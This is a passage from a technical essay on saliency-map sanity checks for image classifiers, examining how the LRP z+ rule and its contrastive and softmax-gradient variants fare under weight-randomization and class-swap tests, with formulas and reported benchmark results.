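The result for the pixel value times the gradient was less clear, which matters for LRP because the z-rule gives the same map in ReLU networks. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute values with the original map stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps before and after randomization share the same pixel values as a factor, so the bird's shape survives even when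 the gradient is completely different. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over images between a blank baseline and the photograph and multiplies the average by the photograph minus the baseline, behaved the same way.

Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the choice of score. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass, yet on Inception v3 its SSIM was among the highest, close to that of Guided Backprop. Grad-CAM also gave heavily overlapping maps for the top two classes on three of the four networks that Williamson and colleagues tested. Passing the weight-randomization test therefore doesn't guarantee class sensitivity.

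### The z+ rule and its relatives

Sixt and colleagues extended the cascading test to the modified backward rules, including LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution. They randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the last layer to the first and measured SSIM on 200 ImageNet images. The methods fell into the same two groups as in the random-logit test. For one group, which included the z+ rule, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they had randomized some of the convolutional layers, while the maps of the other group changed. They plot these results as curves and give no table of scores.

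Randomizing the output layer can turn a positive logit negative, which reverses the sign of the whole z+ map. Sixt and colleagues also scored the inverted map. Without that, the z+ rule would sometimes have seemed to pass the randomization test only because the logit had changed sign.

They also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. With the bug fixed, the Guided Backprop map does change at that stage, so the original claim that it never changes was too strong. But the map still doesn't change when only the last layer is randomized, which is enough to show that it can't explain how the network chose a class.

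### What rank collapse predicts

Suppose that we randomize every layer above layer $k$. The activations up to layer $k$ depend only on the image and the weights below, so they stay the same, and so do the transition matrices $Z_1, \dots, Z_k$. The new weights can affect the heatmap only through the relevance that arrives at layer $k$. If $r_k$ was the old relevance there and $r'_k$ is the new one, then

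$$r_0 = Z_1 \cdots Z_k \, r_k, \qquad r'_0 = Z_1 \cdots Z_k \, r'_k .$$

If the product $Z_1 \cdots Z_k$ is close to a rank-1 matrix, both heatmaps have nearly the same pattern. Under the z+ rule, $r_k$ sums to the old logit $f$ and $r'_k$ to the new logit $f'$. After division by these logits, the contraction bound from the class comparison applies to the lower $k$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{r_0}{f} - \frac{r'_0}{f'} \right\rVert_1 \le 2 \prod_{l=1}^{k} \delta(Z_l).$$

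The CSC test creates the same situation by putting random numbers directly into the relevance at layer $k$, whereas the weight-randomization test changes that relevance indirectly, by randomizing the weights above. Weight randomization is also more demanding than a class swap in one respect. All the layers can contribute to the collapse when the class changes, but here only the lower $k$ layers can. An SSIM near 1 after the upper half of the network is randomized implies that the lower half removes most differences on its own.

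Once the lower layers are random too, rank collapse no longer implies that the relevance map will resemble the original, because two matrix products can both be close to rank 1 and still have different patterns. Any similarity that remains must come from the image and the architecture.

The z+ rule can produce such similarity in a simple way. Take a layer with random weights, and let $i$ be one of its inputs. The relevance of $i$ is

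$$R_i = a_i \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j .$$

If many neurons $j$ contribute to the sum, their random weights average out and $R_i$ is roughly proportional to the activation $a_i$, so the relevance map shows roughly how active each neuron is. Summing over channels strengthens this effect. For normally distributed weights, the relevance that a neuron gives to a position with 512 equally active channels varies by only about 6% from one set of random weights to another, and with 51 active channels by only about 20%. Under the z-rule, the positive and negative weights mostly cancel, so the total at a position has no such stable part.

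### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object to using the test to rank or discard methods. Five of the six authors also wrote the original LRP paper. The group accepts that an explanation should depend on the weights, but argues that a method can score badly for reasons other than insensitivity to them, and can score well because its maps are noisy.

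#### Disagreement with occlusion

They began with a discrepancy between occlusion tests and the weight-randomization test. Occlusion tests measure a map's faithfulness by how fast the network's score falls as the tester covers the pixels the map ranks highest. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did clearly better on occlusion tests than the gradient, the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients, but worse on the weight-randomization test.

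The supplement by Binder, Weber and colleagues describes their occlusion test, which used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. For each map, they found the 30 regions with the highest average relevance and replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. Blurring removes the texture but keeps the colors, so the altered image looks less artificial than one with random patches. The regions were 15 pixels wide in the main experiment and 8 in a second one. They repeated the test on 4,000 more ImageNet images and on 5,000 images from MSCOCO, a dataset of scenes with several objects, and LRP still outperformed the gradient methods. The results are shown as curves without printed values.

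The discrepancy is real, but when an image shows a single object, a class-insensitive map can do well at occlusion, just as it can at finding the object. Guided Backprop fits this account because it does well at occlusion although its map doesn't depend on the last layer. The MSCOCO images are a better check because they contain several objects. However, Binder and colleagues explained only the top-ranked label for each image, which probably often belonged to the most prominent object. An occlusion test of class sensitivity would have to cover the pixels ranked highest for one class and check whether that class's score fell more than another's.

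Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion also has weaknesses, since the altered images are partly implausible and the results depend on how a region is covered. But they argue that occlusion at least measures a property of the trained network, whereas the weight-randomization test examines a network that nobody would use.

#### Noise lowers the similarity score

The factor of SSIM that compares contrast and pattern rises with the covariance of corresponding windows in the two maps. If the covariance can't be negative, the factor is smallest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so they get almost the best possible result in the test. For such maps, scaled from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each window, the factor is about 0.01 at the usual $c_2$ of 0.0009.

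Binder and colleagues prove the same result for the Spearman correlation and for the mean squared error between normalized maps, so replacing SSIM with either doesn't remove the problem. The squared error is about 2 for two unrelated maps that average zero, and Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients. That could mean that randomization changed the explanations completely, or that the maps were mostly noise from the start. Earlier research had found that gradients in deep ReLU networks are statistically much like noise.

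The same argument applies to how Adebayo and colleagues normalized the maps. They divided each map by its largest absolute value, which varies widely between maps because it depends on a single extreme pixel. The supplement recommends dividing by the square root of the average squared relevance instead.

This objection is convincing for good scores. The gradient's low SSIM doesn't make it a better explanation than a method with an SSIM of 0.5. But noise can't explain bad scores, since it makes maps less alike. An SSIM near 1 means that the map is stable and that randomizing the weights hardly changed it.

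#### Some of the network survives randomization

The remaining objection is that randomizing the top layers changes the network less than one might think, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Binder and colleagues give three reasons.

The first concerns pixels that the lower layers don't respond to. If no neuron at layer $k$ responds to a pixel, no higher layer can either, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful method must give that pixel no relevance in both cases. Flat background therefore stays blank in both maps, and windows that contain only such background have an SSIM near 1.

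They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the network up to layer 12, randomizing everything above it, and drawing LRP maps for three ImageNet photographs with five sets of random weights each. The maps explained the logits for "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the angler's fingers and the flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while the lake and the grass had little relevance in either case. Maps that explained only the summed activations of layer 12 had a similar structure.

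This experiment is weak evidence about the z+ rule. Binder and colleagues used a mixture of rules: LRP-gamma in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ falling from 1 to 0.01 toward the output, and the z-rule in the dense layers. They judged the maps by eye and reported only that the similarity scores would be significantly above zero. One would expect a faithful map to score well above zero on these photographs, but such a score is far from the near-identity that Sixt and colleagues measured.

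Their second reason applies to networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's activations past the next few layers and add them back in. When they randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated, so the network still computed much the same function. When they randomized a layer in the last block, the part of the LRP map that passed through the random weights changed a lot, but the part that passed through the skip connection hardly changed. The skip connection supplied most of the relevance, so the whole map looked the same.

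In that case the stable map is correct, and a method that changed more would be less faithful. But the argument is about randomizing a single layer. Cascading randomization starts with the output layer, and randomizing that layer's weights changes which features raise each logit, even if every activation below it stays the same. The z+ maps also hardly changed in VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

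The third reason is a theorem about which activations matter to a neuron with random weights. Take two groups of its inputs, $X_L$ with large activations and $X_S$ with small ones, such that every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any in $X_S$. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

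$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}} \right),$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of inputs in a group. The proof uses the fact that both totals are normally distributed, and the ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution.

| How many times larger the activations are (K) | Groups of equal size | Ten times as many small activations |
|---|---|---|
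| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% |

Strong activations therefore tend to dominate whatever the weights are. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three networks on 1,000 images and found them low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero. They also proved that several explanation methods, including the alpha-beta rule and gradient times input, give more relevance to larger positive contributions within a single neuron. Active regions should therefore stay prominent in the map after randomization.

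The theorem explains why the animals in a photograph still stand out against the grass, but it doesn't imply that two equally active animals should keep the same shares of relevance. In the first row of the table, with $K = 1$ and groups of equal size, the second group overtakes the first in a quarter of the cases where the first is positive, and the first is negative half of the time. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, randomizing the output layer should therefore often change which animal supports the explained logit. A faithful map has to reflect that change, whereas a z+ map whose lower layers have collapsed will show the two animals in the same proportions as before.

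The comparison between rules also counts against this explanation of the near-identical maps. In a ReLU network, the z-rule and the z+ rule use the same activations and random weights, so if the activations alone fixed the heatmap, it would hardly change under the z-rule either. Noise is probably part of the reason z-rule maps change, as Binder and colleagues could reply, but it comes from the signed weights, which also carry the information about what the new top layers compute.

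#### What they conclude

Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the explanation. In the published paper, they advise against using the score to discriminate between methods. The 2022 preprint limits this advice to comparisons between methods that pass the test, which is easier to defend. Under that version, a method whose map never changes still fails, and the size of the change has no meaning for methods that pass.

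### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only on pixels that the unchanged lower layers respond to, and leaving out the relevance that travels through skip connections. These corrections would remove the similarity that even a faithful map must have. However, they would have to be adapted to each architecture, whereas the original test was attractive mainly because it worked on any network. Randomizing from the bottom up is another option, because it destroys the strong activations their theorem depends on. But it would reveal less about the z+ rule, whose problem is that the upper layers have too little influence.

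The training task can also distort the result. According to Binder and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some methods seem to fail the randomization test because of the task, although they depend on the weights. For example, if every training image has one object on an empty background, the trained and random networks can both respond mainly to the object because the image contains nothing else. Binder and colleagues also cite Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), who found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

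This confound doesn't explain why rules differ on the same network and images, but it is a reason to distrust a single failure on simple data. Photographs with several objects reduce the problem, as they do for the class swap.

In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two further changes to the test. Their smoothed test averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of random variation. Their other test replaces the similarity score with a measure of how complex a map is before and after randomizing the entire network, assuming that a random network should produce a more complex map.

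The complexity test avoids rewarding noise when comparing two maps. But because it randomizes all the weights at once, it can't show which layers a map depends on. A z+ map could become more complex when the early layers are randomized, even if it contains almost no information from the last layer.

### Comparing paths instead of pixels

*Playing the Network Backward* moves the comparison from the heatmap to the backward pass itself. Under its random-walk account of the alpha-beta rule, each network has a probability distribution over paths. Randomizing the weights changes that distribution, and the paper measures the change with the Hellinger distance. For path distributions $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$,

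$$H(\Pi_A, \Pi_B) = \sqrt{\,1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\, \Pi_B(\zeta)}\,},$$

where the sum runs over all paths $\zeta$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no path in common. A network has far too many paths to list, but each step of the walk depends only on the current state, so a single backward pass can compute the sum layer by layer.

The experiment covered VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, using similar path descriptions for the gradient and the alpha-beta rule. The distance rose at the first randomized layer and leveled off near the value for two fully random networks. That value is below 1 because some walks end early at inactive neurons and reach the same stopping state in both networks. Among the walks that reach the input, the distance between two random networks is about 1.

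The heatmaps changed much less. On ViT-B/16, the alpha2-beta1 map kept a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value under full randomization, the highest of any method compared, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. On VGG-16, LRP-epsilon kept correlations of 0.341 and 0.457, respectively. For individual images, the distance between paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with a correlation of at most 0.19 in either direction.

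These figures don't cover the z+ rule, and they aren't directly comparable with those of Sixt and colleagues, who used SSIM. A correlation of 0.454 means that some structure survives randomization, but the maps aren't nearly identical. The LRP-epsilon result also shows that maps from a rule without rank collapse can stay moderately similar, as one would expect if the image and its activations account for part of the similarity.

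The large path distance doesn't mean that the heatmap changes much. A path records every neuron the walk visits, so a difference in the upper layers stays in the path at any depth. The heatmap records only where the walks end. Suppose that, in the two-neuron network from the section on rank collapse, new output weights send all the relevance to the second hidden neuron instead of the first. The old paths all start at a different neuron from the new ones, so the two sets don't overlap and $H$ is 1 at any depth. After three layers the endpoints are distributed as $(0.583, 0.417)$ and $(0.556, 0.444)$, a Hellinger distance of only 0.02.

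A large path distance can therefore occur with complete rank collapse. It shows that the backward pass used the upper layers and that the information was lost when the walks merged on their way to the pixels. *Playing the Network Backward* draws the same conclusion: "The map-level failure stands". The finished heatmap no longer contains the information, so recovering it would require looking at the paths or at relevance in the upper layers.

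### What the criticism leaves untouched

The criticism undermines rankings based on the weight-randomization score. We can't conclude that the gradient explains a network better than alpha2-beta1 just because it has a low SSIM, or that DeepLIFT gives good explanations just because it was the only modified rule to pass. A moderate SSIM is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar a faithful map would have been.

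The class swap avoids this dispute because it uses the trained network throughout, so nobody has to decide what a faithful explanation of a partly random network should look like. Some overlap between the maps is expected because the activations are the same for both classes. But in the photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the maps coincide even though the two logits come from different output weights. Noise would have made the maps differ, so it can't explain the match.

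The matrix argument also doesn't depend on SSIM or on random weights. The CSC test keeps the trained weights, and the z+ rule collapsed in that test even on the six-layer network. A defender of the rule would have to show that the columns of the product remain different in trained networks, and a better randomization score wouldn't show that.

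## Contrastive and softmax-gradient starting signals

Between 2016 and 2019, three research groups tried to make z+ heatmaps class-sensitive without changing the lower layers. They changed the starting signal at the output, assigning positive relevance to the requested class and negative relevance to its alternatives, and propagated both through the usual z+ matrices. The resulting heatmaps were clearly better at locating the requested object. But the method doesn't prevent rank collapse, and a long enough chain of layers could probably erase this improvement.

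### Contrastive Excitation Backprop

Zhang and colleagues proposed their remedy in the same 2016 paper that introduced Excitation Backprop. For every output neuron, they imagine a dual neuron whose incoming weights have the opposite sign. If the original neuron detects elephants, its dual detects "non-elephant". They subtract the dual's heatmap from the original's. Let $\bar Z_n^+$ be the z+ matrix computed from the negated output weights. The contrastive map for class $k$ is then

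$$r_0 = Z_1^+ \cdots Z_{n-1}^+ \left( Z_n^+ - \bar Z_n^+ \right) e_k ,$$

with all negative entries set to zero at the end. The software takes two separate steps through the output layer, subtracts the results, and needs only one pass for the rest of the network. As with the plain version, Zhang and colleagues stop at an intermediate layer.

Negating the weights turns inhibiting contributions into exciting ones, so $\bar Z_n^+$ contains each negative contribution's share of the negative total and equals the matrix $Z_n^-$ of the alpha-beta rule. Contrastive Excitation Backprop therefore amounts to setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ in the output layer and using the z+ rule below it. For an output neuron with contributions of 3, 1 and −1, the last hidden layer receives 0.75, 0.25 and −1. These values sum to 0, whereas the ordinary alpha-beta rule preserves the logit.

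Positive and negative relevance cancel only below the last hidden layer, because each neuron in that layer has either a positive or a negative weight to the class. Further down, a neuron that responds to any animal's outline contributes to evidence both for and against "elephant", so it receives positive and negative relevance in similar amounts. A neuron that mainly feeds trunk detectors receives more positive relevance than negative. Zhang and colleagues note that some positive relevance always remains unless the maps for and against the class are identical. Complete rank collapse would make them identical and leave the contrastive map blank.

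### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues evaluated their maps with the Pointing Game. For each class present in an image, the heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The accuracy for a class is its share of hits, and the final score is the average accuracy over all classes. The score doesn't depend on whether the network classified the image correctly, because the test uses the classes present in the image instead of the network's predictions.

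The table gives percent accuracy on the difficult cases, where the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC and 40,137 from MSCOCO, and three networks with retrained output layers. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

| Network | PASCAL VOC, plain z+ | PASCAL VOC, contrastive | MSCOCO, plain z+ | MSCOCO, contrastive |
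|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 52.9 | 61.7 | 27.7 | 37.0 |
| VGG-16 | 55.1 | 66.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

The subtraction added 9 to 12 points on every network, and the gain was no smaller on the deeper ones. On GoogLeNet, the contrastive map gave the best result of the tested methods for 69 of the 80 MSCOCO classes and did especially well on small objects such as remote controls and ties. The maps with and without the subtraction both benefited from a grid of class scores, so the gain must come from the subtraction.

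The gain also persisted through a long backward pass. Zhang and colleagues compared contrastive maps taken from three depths of GoogLeNet, from a layer near the output to the first pooling layer, and accuracy changed little. The map near the output was slightly worse because it has only 7 positions along its shorter side. The small change in accuracy fits the earlier argument that convolutions mix distant positions slowly.

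Subtracting a dual map doesn't help every method. For the gradient, the dual map has the same magnitudes as the original, so the difference is zero everywhere. For CAM, the dual is the original with its sign reversed, so the brightest point stays where it was. Subtraction did help deconvolution, raising its score on the difficult PASCAL VOC cases from 49.4% to 67.7%. Deconvolution discards negative values in the backward pass and, in tests by Sixt and colleagues, also ignored the later layers.

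### Two versions of contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues carried the idea over to LRP in 2018, with a pass that continues to the pixels. They compute one map $R$ for the requested class and another map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for everything that is not the class, and keep the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

Their two versions differ in how they represent the opposite of a class. CLRP1 uses the other output neurons. If the requested class has logit $S$ and the network has $N$ classes, the pass for the dual map starts with $S$ divided equally among the other $N-1$ neurons. CLRP2 negates the output weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. For a hidden neuron only CLRP2 makes sense, because the other neurons in its layer don't represent its opposite, so Gu and colleagues used that version for the toy-shop photograph.

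Both maps start from the same total $S$, and conservation keeps their totals equal down to the pixels, so Gu and colleagues could subtract the maps without normalizing them first. They wanted to avoid dividing by the maximum because a single noisy pixel can determine it.

Sixt and colleagues give a different formula for the method, in which the other classes keep their own logits and each map is divided by its sum before the subtraction. This can behave badly because many logits in a large classifier are negative and their sum may be close to zero. Gu and colleagues' procedure doesn't have this problem.

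On VGG-16, both versions separated zebras from elephants in photographs where the plain maps had marked both animals. Gu and colleagues report that, across many images with several objects, the new maps were always class-discriminative but not always meaningful. They suggest this may be partly because the network was trained on single-label images.

Gu and colleagues tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Pointing at the center of an ImageNet photograph already scores high in the Pointing Game, so they made the test stricter. They kept only the most relevant pixels, enough to hold a given percentage of the map's total relevance, and counted a hit if all of them lay inside the object's bounding box. Both contrastive versions of LRP did much better than plain LRP at every percentage on AlexNet and VGG-16. They also beat the other methods, except that Guided Backprop was more accurate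 on VGG-16 at high percentages. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't print the values.

They also covered the 9 by 9 patch around the map's brightest point with the dataset's average colors and measured how far the true class's activation fell. A larger drop indicates a better map.

| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
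| Plain LRP (z+) | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrast increased the drop by 25% to 29% on AlexNet, but by only 4% to 5% on VGG-16. A smaller increase would be expected if less of the class difference remains in the deeper network, but two networks are too few to establish a trend, and the Pointing Game results of Zhang and colleagues show no such decline. Guided Backprop scored best on VGG-16 even though it ignores the last layer, so this test, like other occlusion tests on images with one object, is a poor measure of class sensitivity.

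Gu and colleagues left GoogLeNet out of the measurements because they found that the zero padding in its convolutional layers strongly affected the output and spoiled the maps.

### The softmax gradient as a starting signal

CLRP1 penalizes all the other classes equally, whether or not the network considers them likely. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, let the network's probabilities set the penalties. Softmax turns the logits $y_j$ into probabilities

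$$p_j = \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}},$$

and the starting signal is the gradient of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to each logit:

$$(r_n)_j = \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y_j} = \begin{cases} p_t (1 - p_t) & \text{if } j = t, \\ -\,p_t\, p_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

From there, the z+ rule propagates the relevance down to the pixels, where the pixel rule from deep Taylor decomposition replaces it. Negative values in the final map are set to zero.

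Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes, and the first is the target. The softmax-gradient signal is $0.7 \cdot 0.3 = 0.21$ for the target, and $-0.7 \cdot 0.2 = -0.14$ and $-0.7 \cdot 0.1 = -0.07$ for the other two. CLRP1 puts $S$ on the target and $-S/2$ on each of the others. The last column of the table shows each signal divided by its value for the target.

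| Starting signal | First class (0.7) | Second class (0.2) | Third class (0.1) | Scaled to 1 on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LRP | $S$ | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| CLRP1 | $S$ | $-S/2$ | $-S/2$ | (1, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Softmax gradient | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 | (1, −0.67, −0.33) |

Both contrastive signals sum to zero. The softmax gradient divides the penalty among the rival classes in proportion to their probabilities, so here the second class receives two thirds of it.

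The difference between CLRP1 and the softmax gradient looks small with three classes but is larger on ImageNet. There, CLRP1 gives each of the 999 rivals about 0.1% of the penalty, so it subtracts a pattern averaged over all other classes. If two rivals again had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and the rest had zero, the softmax gradient would still give the stronger rival 67%. The pass would then mostly compare the target with that one class, and evidence for that class would count heavily against a pixel.

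This may explain why CLRP1 seemed to have more trouble than the softmax gradient with the bird photographs that Iwana and colleagues examined. ImageNet has about 60 bird classes, so the most probable rivals for a picture of a water ouzel are presumably other birds. The softmax gradient would then remove what birds have in common. Iwana and colleagues also object that a uniform penalty can remove all the relevance from a hidden neuron that strongly supports the target, merely because several irrelevant classes use it too.

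When one rival is very strong, the maps for the two classes become negatives of each other. In the zebra and elephant photograph from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, the logits were 16.87 for "zebra" and 16.28 for "African elephant". If the other classes have negligible probabilities, softmax gives about 0.64 and 0.36. The signal for "zebra" is then 0.23 on the zebra neuron and −0.23 on the elephant neuron, and the signal for "African elephant" is the exact opposite. The heatmaps are therefore also opposite, and once negative values are set to zero, no pixel is positive in both. This makes the class-swap test useless, because the two maps would differ completely even if neither showed where the network found its evidence.

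#### Very confident predictions

The softmax gradient is largest when the target's probability is 0.5, where the target receives 0.25, and it shrinks toward zero as the network becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.999, the target receives $0.999 \cdot 0.001 = 0.000999$, and the other classes together receive the same amount with a negative sign. The whole heatmap shrinks in proportion, so an image classified with probability 0.999 gets about 0.5% of the relevance of one classified with probability 0.7.

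Scaling fixes this because the backward pass is linear. Iwana and colleagues divide each finished map by its largest absolute value before displaying it. Dividing the starting signal by $p_t(1-p_t)$ gives the same picture. Scaling doesn't affect their tests, which use only the brightest point of the map or the order of its pixels.

At probabilities of 0.999, 0.0008 and 0.0002, the scaled signal is (1, −0.8, −0.2), so a class with a probability of less than one in a thousand shapes the map as much as a likely alternative would. Scaling also hides how confident the network was. If the network is so certain that the computer rounds $p_t$ to exactly 1, the formula gives a signal of zero on the target, which no scaling can recover. Software can avoid this by summing the other probabilities instead of subtracting $p_t$ from 1.

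#### Results

Iwana and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. They modified the Pointing Game again, counting each pixel above a threshold as a hit if it lay inside the bounding box. They set the threshold by the fraction of positive pixels to keep, whereas Gu and colleagues had used the fraction of total relevance, so the curves in the two papers aren't comparable. The softmax-gradient maps were the most accurate of the LRP-based maps, and they were more accurate than Guided Grad-CAM when more than 67% of the positive pixels remained. Below that, Guided Grad-CAM was better.

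They repeated the patch test with patches between 1 and 9 pixels wide and measured the drop in the target's probability. For the correct class, covering the brightest point of the softmax-gradient map lowered the probability more than covering the brightest point of the CLRP or plain LRP map at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM produced a slightly larger drop than the softmax-gradient map for patches at least 5 pixels wide.

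Iwana and colleagues also ran a variant of this test that is more informative about class sensitivity, in which they explained the class with the second-highest probability. That class often belongs to another object in the picture. The softmax gradient now did best at every patch size, and CLRP beat Guided Grad-CAM. With plain LRP, covering the brightest point *raised* the probability of the class being explained, as one would expect from a class-insensitive map. Iwana and colleagues conclude that the brightest point must have been on the main object, so the patch hid evidence for the competing class.

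The measure favors the softmax gradient. The signal describes what changes the target's probability, and the test measures changes in that probability, whereas plain LRP explains the logit. The Pointing Game doesn't have this bias, and it ranked the LRP-based methods in the same order.

The method also did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was only a minor part of the scene, as with "chocolate sauce". When the target was minor, the penalties from other objects outweighed its relevance, and CLRP failed in the same way. Another problem is that all the LRP-based methods produced very sparse maps on InceptionV3.

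### When contrast lowers the score

With a contrastive starting signal, the map shows what supports the chosen class more than the others, instead of everything that supports it. Evidence that several classes share disappears from the map, even if the network relies on it.

In the ImageNet box test of Zhang and colleagues, contrast raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%. The contrastive map usually marked only the most distinctive part of an object, so the box came out too small. They saw a similar trade-off when they located phrases from image captions. Among the five best candidate boxes, contrast raised the share of correctly found phrases from 37.7% to 47.6% for clothing and from 16.1% to 24.5% for body parts, but lowered it from 68.6% to 63.5% for people.

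The largest drop comes from video. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino et al., 2017) extended the method to networks that combine a convolutional network for each frame with a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next. It ran the Pointing Game on about 3,000 videos with boxes around the people performing an action. Plain maps scored 61.5% and contrastive maps 39.1%. For the action "surfing", the plain map marked the surfer, while the contrastive map marked the waves. For "basketball dunk", the contrastive map marked the hoop. People appear in most of the videos, so a person is weak evidence for any one action. The contrastive map may well explain the classification better here, but it is scored as a miss because the boxes are around the people.

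Contrast helped them find when an action happened. They joined clips of two different actions and used the method to find the segment showing one of the actions. For 65-frame segments, with the length given in advance, average precision rose from 56.3% with plain maps to 73.5% with contrastive ones. The advantage was less clear on real, untrimmed videos. The frame with the most relevance was correct 65.1% of the time, about as often as the frame with the highest predicted probability (65.8%), while a random frame was correct 57.3% of the time.

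Bargal and colleagues located the action in time from each frame's total relevance, which rank collapse below the recurrent layer doesn't change. This may be one reason timing worked well. Each frame goes through its own copy of the convolutional network, so relevance can't move between frames in these layers, and conservation preserves each frame's total.

### What the subtraction leaves

The z+ backward pass is a matrix product, so it is linear. For two starting signals $s$ and $s'$, and $C = Z_1^+ \cdots Z_n^+$,

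$$C s - C s' = C\,(s - s').$$

Subtracting two finished heatmaps therefore gives the same result as sending the difference of their starting signals through the network once, which, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, saves a pass. The difference $s - s'$ sums to zero, and each layer multiplies the size of a zero-sum vector by at most its contraction coefficient. A plain z+ map consists of a pattern that all classes share and a small class-specific part. The subtraction removes the shared pattern and leaves the class-specific part, which the collapse has shrunk.

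In the earlier example with two neurons per layer, the two classes had relevance of $(0.583, 0.417)$ and $(0.556, 0.444)$ after three layers. The contrastive signal starts as $(1, -1)$ and becomes $(0.027, -0.027)$ after the same three layers. Setting the negative value to zero and scaling the maximum to 1 gives $(1, 0)$, which puts all the relevance on the correct input. So contrast can recover a class difference that the collapse has made invisible in the plain maps.

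The scaled map would look the same if the two classes had differed in most of their relevance, so a user can't tell whether a bright contrastive map represents half of the evidence or a thousandth of it. Comparing the totals of the contrastive and plain maps before scaling would give a rough idea of the share.

The shared pattern cancels only if the positive and negative parts of the signal have equal totals. Otherwise, the surplus travels down the network like ordinary relevance, without shrinking, and produces the shared pattern at the pixels. This can easily hide a class difference that has shrunk at every layer. An implementation that keeps positive biases in the denominator can cause a surplus, because the two parts then lose different amounts to the biases. Gu and colleagues left the biases out.

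This is probably also why normalization made such a difference in Zhang and colleagues' results. When they passed the contrastive signal down without normalizing each neuron's shares, accuracy on the difficult PASCAL VOC cases fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the accuracy of pointing at the center of the image. Computing the two unnormalized maps separately and scaling them to equal totals before subtracting raised it only to 58.1%.

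Rounding errors set a further limit. If the two-neuron network had 16 layers, the difference at each pixel would be about 0.000000004, while single-precision numbers near 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart. Subtracting two finished maps would then give only rounding errors. Propagating the difference directly doesn't fully solve this, because rounding in the first layers creates a tiny surplus that doesn't shrink. Gu and colleagues got clean contrastive maps from VGG-16, which suggests that it isn't near this limit.

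### Does contrast cure the collapse?

Sixt and colleagues accept that both contrastive methods increase class sensitivity, but they argue that the convergence remains. They compare contrastive LRP to the difference map between "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel", which has a tiny L1-norm. Contrastive Excitation Backprop puts negative entries only into the output layer's matrix, so the matrices below it are still non-negative and their product still converges. They write that the heatmaps would become insensitive to the class again if the network had more dense layers.

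They don't test that prediction, and the existing results don't support a strong version of it. In VGG-16, two of the three dense layers come after the subtraction, and contrast still added almost 12 points in the Pointing Game. Gu and colleagues also separated the zebra from the elephant on VGG-16, starting from single output neurons, without the grid of scores that helped Zhang and colleagues.

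Shrinking alone doesn't make a scaled map class-insensitive either. In the two-neuron network, the contrastive maps for the two classes stay perfectly distinct at any depth if the arithmetic is exact. The prediction holds only if the surviving differences become alike across classes. The following inference, which is not a published result, suggests that they do in a deep enough network. Some zero-sum signals shrink more slowly than others, so after many layers the slowest-shrinking one dominates, whatever the starting signal was.

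Suppose a network has three neurons in every layer and the same transition matrix throughout:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.30 & 0.05 \\ 0.30 & 0.40 & 0.30 \\ 0.05 & 0.30 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix}.$$

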